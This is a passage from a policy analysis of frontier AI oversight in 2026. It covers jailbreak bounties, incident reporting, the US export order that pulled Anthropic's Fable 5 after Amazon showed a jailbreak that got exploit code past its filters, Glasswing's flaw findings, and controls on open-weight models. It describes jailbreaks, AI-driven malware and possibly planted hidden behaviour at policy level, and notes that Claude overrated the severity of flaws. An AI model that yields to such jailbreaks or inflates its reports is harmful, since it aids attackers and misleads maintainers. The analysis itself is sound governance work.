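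Some developers pay for such findings. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to bypass new filters meant to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons. Over about 3,700 hours, 339 participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The company learned about weaknesses before criminals could use them, for a tiny fraction of what the model cost. But a contest run by the developer covers only the products and kinds of harm the developer chooses.

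A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so reporting it to only one can leave the others exposed. Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have an agreement on sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how companies use it are unclear. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and a centre that passes each report to every affected company.

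Legal protection matters because researchers who test a provider's safeguards may break its terms of service and lose their accounts, or fear a lawsuit. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation.

Software security has a partial answer to the question of when to publish. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publication, which gives the maker time to prepare a patch and a reason to hurry. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made software makers almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

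This may work less well for jailbreaks, because a filter that blocks one jailbreak often leaves close variants working, whereas a patch can close a software flaw completely. A hosted provider can at least improve its filter afterwards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't protect copies already in use. A researcher who finds a new attack that works on both kinds of model would do better to share the details privately with hosted providers and publish enough for others to judge how fragile the safeguards are.

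### The record of other industries

#### Aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and nearly hit the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane later crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

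NASA's analysts remove identifying details from the reports, then send out safety alerts and a newsletter. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment also improved, so nobody can say how many accidents the reports prevented.

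There is better evidence that legal protection increases reporting. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to let air traffic controllers report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it, according to Nørbjerg (2003), *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*. Comparing two years can't separate the effect of the legal protection from that of the publicity and training that came with it. Still, a 65-fold rise is too large to explain by chance or by an increase in the incidents themselves.

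#### Data breaches

Data breach disclosure laws have a measured effect on harm itself. American states adopted them at different times, and *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares states before and after adoption, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The paper estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. It also estimates that breaches caused up to 35% of known identity thefts, so the reduction in all identity theft would be about 2% at most.

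These laws require a company, without relying on immunity, to tell the people whose data it lost, who can then change a password or freeze their credit. The threat of embarrassment may also lead companies to protect data better. The effect is small, perhaps because many people ignore the letters and others receive them after a thief has already used the data.

#### Medicine

Doctors and hospitals have reported adverse events for decades, but most go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Classen and colleagues (2011) searched 795 patient records from three American hospitals for signs of harm, such as the use of an antidote, and found 354 adverse events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had caught four.

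The few reports that are filed can still lead to action. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) identified 462 medicines that at least one country withdrew because of adverse reactions, and the evidence for about 70% of them included anecdotal reports. But the median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years. Unlike a drug, whose effects do not change in that time, a frontier model is obsolete long before six years have passed.

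A high number of reports does not mean that a hospital is dangerous. Howell and colleagues (2015) found no association between how often English hospitals reported incidents and their death rates. An AI regulator that ranked developers by number of reports would mostly penalise those that look hardest for incidents.

#### Cyber incidents

Cybersecurity shows the risk of letting companies decide which incidents to report. Under American stock market guidance, companies have long been expected to disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors, but managers judge which ones do. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light. Companies therefore seem to have withheld the more serious attacks.

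Newer rules set firmer deadlines. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once the agency's rules apply. The law also limits how a report can be used against the company that files it. China gives most network operators four hours to report larger incidents. These rules are too recent for their effect on the number of attacks to have been measured well.

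#### What AI reporting has and lacks

Aviation's record suggests that people report more when they do not fear punishment and when the body that analyses their reports is not also the regulator that disciplines them. Frontier AI has neither arrangement. SB 53 gives developers confidentiality but no general immunity, and the attorney general who could act on a report is already in court with OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbours, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal in 2024, with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* also proposed an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, much as accident investigators do in aviation.

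Policymakers can't copy aviation's form of immunity unchanged. It protects pilots who would otherwise risk their livelihoods by reporting a mistake, but a large developer might use it to escape liability for harm it could easily have prevented. A sensible version would cover near misses and honest errors, but not injuries to others or warnings that managers knowingly ignored. Anonymity would also protect reporters less in AI than in aviation, which has thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so competitors could often guess which one a report describes.

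Feedback is the feature AI already has in part, mostly through voluntary publication. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in July worked within days because OpenAI published what had happened. A confidential filing with California, followed by an aggregated summary the next January, would probably not have led Anthropic to search its transcripts that month. The industry also seems to see the need for feedback. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) emphasises getting useful information promptly to the people who can act on it.

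Evidence from hospitals suggests investing in active searches for incidents instead of waiting for reports. Classen and colleagues found almost 90 times as many adverse events in patient records as hospital staff had reported. Developers keep far more complete records of their agents than hospitals do of patients, and they can use models to search those records. Requiring developers to search, with an outside check on their method, might reveal more incidents than shortening the reporting deadline again.

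### Open-weight models

Reports about open-weight models will be rare even if people often misuse them. The developer has no record of what happens on other people's machines. Someone who commits a crime with a downloaded copy won't report it, and an honest company that sees its modified copy misbehave has a frontier developer's duty to report only if it meets the legal definition of one. The victim may see only an intrusion, with no sign of whether a model was involved or which one. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace agents, which could help with hosted systems, but an attacker who controls the weights and the software can usually remove an identifying mark.

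This makes incident counts a poor basis for comparing hosted and open-weight models. If criminals misused each kind 100 times, and providers detected half of the hosted cases while investigators traced one in twenty of the open-weight cases, the public record would show 50 incidents for hosted models and 5 for open-weight models. Open-weight models would appear ten times safer despite equal misuse.

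In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that adapts its strategy to each device. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this more concerning than the Hugging Face breach and argue that open models and agents urgently need independent reporting. The best sources would be victims, security firms, hospitals and other organisations that see the damage. A public agency could collect their reports and look for common patterns without first proving which model was responsible. However, the agency would learn about misuse only after an attack had reached someone.

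### Reports that come too late

A report can't recover stolen weights or undo a deadly attack. If the first serious accident with a model is also the worst, a system that collects reports only after harm offers no protection against it. This objection largely applies to the American state laws, since three of their four categories require harm.

It is weaker against a system that collects near misses, because a dangerous fault often causes near misses before it causes a disaster. Suppose near misses from a certain fault happen *r* times as often as disasters, both at a constant rate, and that developers detect and report a share *q* of the near misses. If every report leads to an immediate and effective repair, the chance that a repair comes before the first disaster is *rq* / (*rq* + 1). With ten near misses for each disaster, that chance is 91% if all near misses are reported and 83% if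 half are. If AI developers reported only 6%, the median rate found in studies of drug reaction reporting, it would be 38%.

Those figures rest on optimistic assumptions about repairs, and the ratio of ten to one is invented. Some disasters, perhaps including theft by a skilled intelligence service, may give no warning, in which case *r* is zero and reporting does nothing. But the calculation suggests that detecting and reporting more near misses is more valuable when few are currently detected and reported, as is the case in AI.

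The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI 11 days' warning of the Hugging Face breach. Even if California had required a report of the alert, its 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. New York's 72-hour reporting period might not have started, because OpenAI's staff had not judged the alert serious enough to stop the run. A brief notice within a day or two could have reached an outside analyst in time, but it would have prevented the breach only if the analyst had recognised the danger and persuaded or compelled OpenAI to stop the tests.

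## Restricting hosted models: licences, staged access and export orders

A provider can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, for one customer or for everybody. A government that wants to restrict the model therefore needs to order only one company to act. It is much harder to stop particular people from using the model while everyone else keeps access.

### Ways to limit access

Providers can check identities, sort users into tiers and suspend accounts on their own initiative. Governments can add a licence or an export order.

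| Method | What it needs in order to bind | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Documents that are hard to fake; resellers that check their own customers | False or borrowed identities; accounts bought from others |
| Tiers for vetted users | A workable test of who is a defender; safeguards that hold for everyone else | Jailbreaks in the public tier; stolen logins or dishonest staff in the vetted one |
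| Monitoring and suspension | Stored records of requests; staff who act on alerts | Requests spread over many accounts or disguised as ordinary work |
| Government licence | A legal power, a definition of the models it covers, officials able to judge applications, penalties | Licensed intermediaries; models from countries without such a rule |
| Export order | Legal authority over the transaction, penalties, a way to tell foreign users from domestic ones | Domestic users acting for foreign ones; substitutes from abroad |

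The resellers who supplied Claude to Chinese laboratories got past identity checks and suspensions by replacing each closed account with another. Few opportunistic misusers would go to that much trouble, so even imperfect checks can stop some of them.

Tiers let a provider offer the same model to different people with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who must apply and qualify. The company's ordinary models block most cybersecurity work because filters cannot reliably distinguish defenders from attackers, as Hugging Face found after its breach. With vetting, the provider judges the applicant rather than the request, but it also makes mistakes. If 10,000 honest security teams and 10 criminal groups apply, and the provider rejects 5% of the honest teams and 90% of the criminal groups,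 it shuts out 500 honest teams and admits one criminal group.

Monitoring can catch some malicious users whom vetting misses. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept all traffic on its strongest class of models for 30 days, including that of business customers. It does this partly to detect attacks that are visible only across many requests, though customers lose some privacy.

Unlike these private measures, a licence stays in place when customers complain or a rival offers easier terms. The United States has no licensing law for frontier models, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims any power to create a licensing scheme. Ten days after the president signed the order, his administration used export law to restrict two hosted models.

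### The release of Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable's filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

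Anthropic set the filters to catch many harmless requests, so that someone who got just past them would usually reach only harmless material. Outside testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although Anthropic disclosed that Britain's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

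Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users worldwide that night. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. Business customers had a further problem because many had built the models into their own software. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to trace every tool and automated agent through which a foreign employee or contractor might reach a restricted model.

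### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts with Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

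The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tested produced the same demonstration, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

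If Anthropic's own comparison is right, the marginal risk from this jailbreak was close to zero. The government could still have worried that a method for getting a harmless task past Fable's filters might lead to one that works for a dangerous task, since those filters restricted the use of the strongest hacking model then on offer. AISI's partial success makes that a reasonable concern.

The government's other conduct makes its motives harder to judge. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic earlier in the year.

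Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that no provider can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism, in an essay earlier that month.

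On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. Five weeks later, one of the four, Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" with Republican Nathaniel Moran. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the bill followed OpenAI's Hugging Face breach.

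### How the order ended

The government first loosened the order for selected defenders. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

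Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. It also made four commitments to the government:

- early access for official testers to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
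- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (The Next Web) reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of measures. Anthropic describes these measures as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The export order therefore gave the government a way to obtain evaluation access that it could only invite developers to offer under Executive Order 14409. In a brief public explanation, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

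### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules he cited concerns military intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. His order, however, covered all foreign nationals.

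American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether a hosted model's users receive any technology, since they send questions and get answers but never see the weights, architecture or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

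The department could reply that distillation makes access a slow form of release, but the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can, with much effort, work out a compiled program's source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is weaker if distillation is as extensive as Anthropic alleges. Even so, distillation seems a better reason to limit how much each customer can extract than to bar a foreigner who asks ten questions a day.

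Rozenshtein sees another possible basis. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which may include tools for cyberattacks, so some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, and whether they could was in dispute. He found the government's authority plausible, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "novel and uncertain". In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to foreign remote use of controlled technology, apparently because its members doubted that existing law covered such use.

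The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. In late September, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) still treated the order's legal basis as contested. Until a court or Congress settles the question, a similar order might bind only companies that choose to comply rather than sue.

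### What the order prevented and what it cost

The order took Fable off the market for about two and a half weeks, after three days on sale. It stopped anyone from using Amazon's jailbreak, but other models could do the same work. It might also have prevented somebody from finding and using a worse jailbreak, but this benefit is speculative because Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable on 30 June.

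The new filter and the commitments to the government are more certain gains. Whether they required a shutdown depends on whose account of the days before 12 June is right. If Anthropic had refused to act, as Sacks says, the order overcame that refusal. But Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards in place before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the problem was probably small enough to fix while the model stayed on sale.

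The order was also a poor fit for the danger, because a jailbreak is as dangerous in an American's hands as in a foreigner's. The government drew the line at citizenship because export law does, and the order became a general recall only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it could have, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian hospital's security team lost the model.

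Ordinary customers could switch to Opus 4.8, also a good model, but they lost some capability and had to change over without notice. The loss to defenders is more concerning. American organisations on the approved list waited two weeks for Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries. Some partners may have been able to use the older Mythos Preview instead, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected and rated Mythos Preview as broadly comparable to Mythos 5.

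A company that finds a weakness in a competitor's or supplier's model may also hesitate to report it, now that it knows a report could lead to a worldwide recall. This effect is harder to measure. A shared standard for judging jailbreaks would reduce the uncertainty about how a government might respond. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first criterion. The companies drafting the standard would all benefit from fewer recalls, so a government would need to set its own threshold for action.

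### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had been restricting its strongest cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview, since the spring for a different purpose. Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before models of that ability became widely available. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 flaws in roughly two months. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations. The partners kept their head start after Fable's release in June because Fable's filters kept the hacking abilities from everyone else.

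Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws by October. Much of this work is invisible to outsiders, because Microsoft or Cisco can repair a flaw in its own product without telling anyone how it was found. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only Anthropic's scanning of open-source software and reporting of flaws to its maintainers.

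Companies that own their code show encouraging signs of fixing flaws faster. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic chose these examples, but it makes sense that such companies would be quick, because the teams that find flaws and the teams that can repair them work for the same employer.

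#### The repair record in open-source software

Progress has been much slower in open-source software, where maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the figures on a dashboard. They cover findings since November 2025, including some from before Glasswing.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
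| Confirmed as real flaws | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer repairs. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and found 217 marked as fixed, only 15 more than in early September. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), and Anthropic had yet to report 193 more. The rest were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

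Depending on the source, maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them. The higher figure is probably more accurate, because the ledger seems to lag behind. In September the dashboard already showed 421 patches, while the ledger showed 202. Garrity (2026) noted this mismatch at the time in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and treated it as a reason to doubt Anthropic's data. But if the dashboard is right, maintainers patched 208 more flaws in about two months, so repairs had not stalled, although the ledger suggests they had.

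Even at that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to work through the 4,458 reported flaws that remained unpatched in November. The real backlog may be smaller, because some of the reports describe flaws that do not exist or hardly matter. More than half of these unpatched reports had also arrived since early September, so maintainers had had little time to deal with them.

The reports became less reliable as Anthropic tried to send them faster. At first, outside firms checked each finding before a maintainer saw it, but people could not keep up with the models. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 findings, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic began offering maintainers free scans whose results they check themselves, and sent unreviewed findings in bulk to those who asked.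 By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. One project can't represent all 680 that received reports, but in this case the new approach moved the checking from Anthropic to Stenberg. Garrity also found in September that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings could therefore work on less serious flaws first.

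Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could also mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, which is the purpose of the project, or that attackers have plenty of easier targets. The number alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A model can therefore find flaws in days, but protecting users from them takes months. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything and release it, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Anthropic counts patches when they are released, not when they are installed. A head start of a few weeks would mostly help large companies that can repair their own products. It would help much less for the volunteers whose code those companies also use. In October Anthropic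 (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

The delay also uses up defenders' head start. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers can find the same flaws independently, attackers can too, and restricting one model does not stop them from using another. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A short deadline may lead large software makers to patch faster, but it could expose users of projects that have nobody available to write the patch.

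### Gold Eagle

The federal government has set up a clearinghouse for the large number of reports. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form it with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to Inside Privacy. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws. According to The Record, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that takes in reports, and a separate system validates, prioritises and securely shares them.

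A clearinghouse could ease some of the problems Glasswing ran into. If several companies scan the same software with similar models, a maintainer may receive the same flaw from each. Gold Eagle could merge the reports, check them once and tell the maintainer which flaws to fix first. It could also warn a power company about a flaw in equipment it uses, even if the finder has never heard of that company. Anthropic promised in its June commitments to take part.

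The arrangement depends on trust, as GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* observes. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Some companies may hesitate to contribute to a system that involves the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks and could use the same flaws to do so. In July it was unclear which companies had joined (Paul Hastings) or what rules would govern information sharing (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

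The White House announcement gave no count of the flaws Gold Eagle had received or helped to repair. It described a system that relies on the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests little or no new money for maintainers. Better sorting would save them time, but someone still has to write and test each patch, and for much open-source software that person is unpaid.

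## Restricting downloadable models: release rules, export controls and blocking

Anthropic could withdraw Fable from every user overnight because its customers never had the weights. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, gave up that option when it published the model's weights in the summer of 2026. A government can prevent a downloadable model from circulating only by stopping its developer from publishing it. After publication, the government can still pressure the companies that store, run or buy copies, and restrict the supply of chips.

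### Approval before publication

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a licensing rule would apply to only a few, and officials could easily identify them. No American law imposes such a rule. The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so developers must evaluate models that do, even if they plan to release the weights. The Commission can order a recall, but this is much less effective for a downloadable model than for a hosted one, because the developer can take down only its own copy.

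Approval can also come in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) looks for options between fully open and fully closed release, since nobody can recall published weights. A regulator might, for example, let a developer send the weights to vetted universities and security firms first. But any recipient might leak them. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. A licence does little to control a model after it leaks, though it can still govern the developer's next one.

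#### The First Amendment

An American licence would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and makes courts wary of rules that require official permission to publish. The closest precedents concern a 1990s rule that required a government licence to post strong encryption software online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel found the rule unconstitutional, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the new hearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

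Model weights fit that reasoning less well because nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads code, although researchers do share weights so that others can study them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A licence tied to a model's measured ability to carry out attacks, with firm deadlines and a right of appeal, would therefore probably stand a better chance in court than one that let officials refuse for reasons of their own.

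A ban on Chinese weights could affect Americans' First Amendment rights. Moonshot has no such rights in Beijing, but the Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive publications from abroad. In January 2025 the court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, mainly because of the data the app collects. That reasoning applies poorly to weights that an American company runs on its own machines, which need not send any data to China.

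### Export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

American export rules generally don't apply to published technology that anyone can obtain, so they can cover a model's weights only while the developer keeps them private.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, was the first American attempt to control model weights specifically. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, to much of the world. The rule left out open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send weights to a single foreign customer, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the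 rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so the rule produced no evidence on whether such a control works.

Khawam argues in Just Security that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. The second point is hard to answer because export law does not cover an American who downloads a model at home. Khawam still sees a use for export controls at the right chokepoints. One candidate was a 2024 proposal to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it never took effect.

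In July 2026 the dispute turned to Chinese models. Lawfare reports that the options under discussion included making companies liable for hosting them, and that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said sanctions were "on the table". An export blacklist mostly stops American companies from supplying the listed firm, so it would not stop an American from downloading that firm's model. Sanctions can forbid dealings in both directions, but American sanctions law exempts most informational materials, and lawyers would argue over whether model weights count. Liability for hosts would affect supply most directly.

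### Hosting platforms and cloud companies

MacCarthy thinks a ban on a dangerous open-weight model could be enforced through the companies that host it. He argues that bad actors would have to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to American law. He concedes that a ban would drive the model underground, but compares the result to the trade in stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies and users avoid.

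"Have to" is too strong, because China has its own model-sharing platforms and file-sharing networks have no owner to sue. Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, expects a ban to stop only legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad download the weights anyway. He is surely right about sophisticated adversaries, but attackers don't always run their own copy of a model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that it linked to Russian state hackers and that got its commands by sending requests to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's interface. Although the weights were public, a host could have cut off these users' access.

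Enforcement would be easiest where the host runs the model and answers requests. A platform that only stores files can recognise an exact copy, but a small change to the weights gives the file a new digital fingerprint. The platform could instead compare the weights themselves, which light retraining usually changes only slightly, but this wouldn't work if the uploader encrypts the file. A cloud company that rents out bare machines often can't tell which model a customer is running without inspecting private workloads.

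Some opponents of export controls also see a role for hosts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges governments to abandon such controls and adds that the firms providing access to models are often best positioned to act. Removing a whole model harms honest users more than closing one abusive account, which barely affects them. Hugging Face's staff relied on a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July break-in after hosted American models blocked their requests.

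### Government purchasing

A procurement ban is the easiest of these controls to carry out, because the government restricts only itself and its contractors. Several American states barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025. An agency can delete its own copies even if others keep theirs, and doing so avoids the risk that a foreign developer has planted hidden behaviour in a model used for government work.

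The ban does not stop a criminal from using a model they have downloaded. It can also miss Chinese models that a supplier may have retrained and sold as its own product. According to MacCarthy, American start-ups and larger companies widely use Chinese open models, so an agency would need to ask its suppliers which models their products are built on.

### Limits on chips

Model weights are useless without hardware, so restricting chips is the one control that can limit, to some extent, the use of copies that already exist. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits the restrictions with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese rivals are finding ways around the restrictions.

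Chip limits may slow Chinese developers down, but may also encourage them to publish their models' weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve all their users and train their next models at the same time. If they publish the weights, others can run the models on their own computers.

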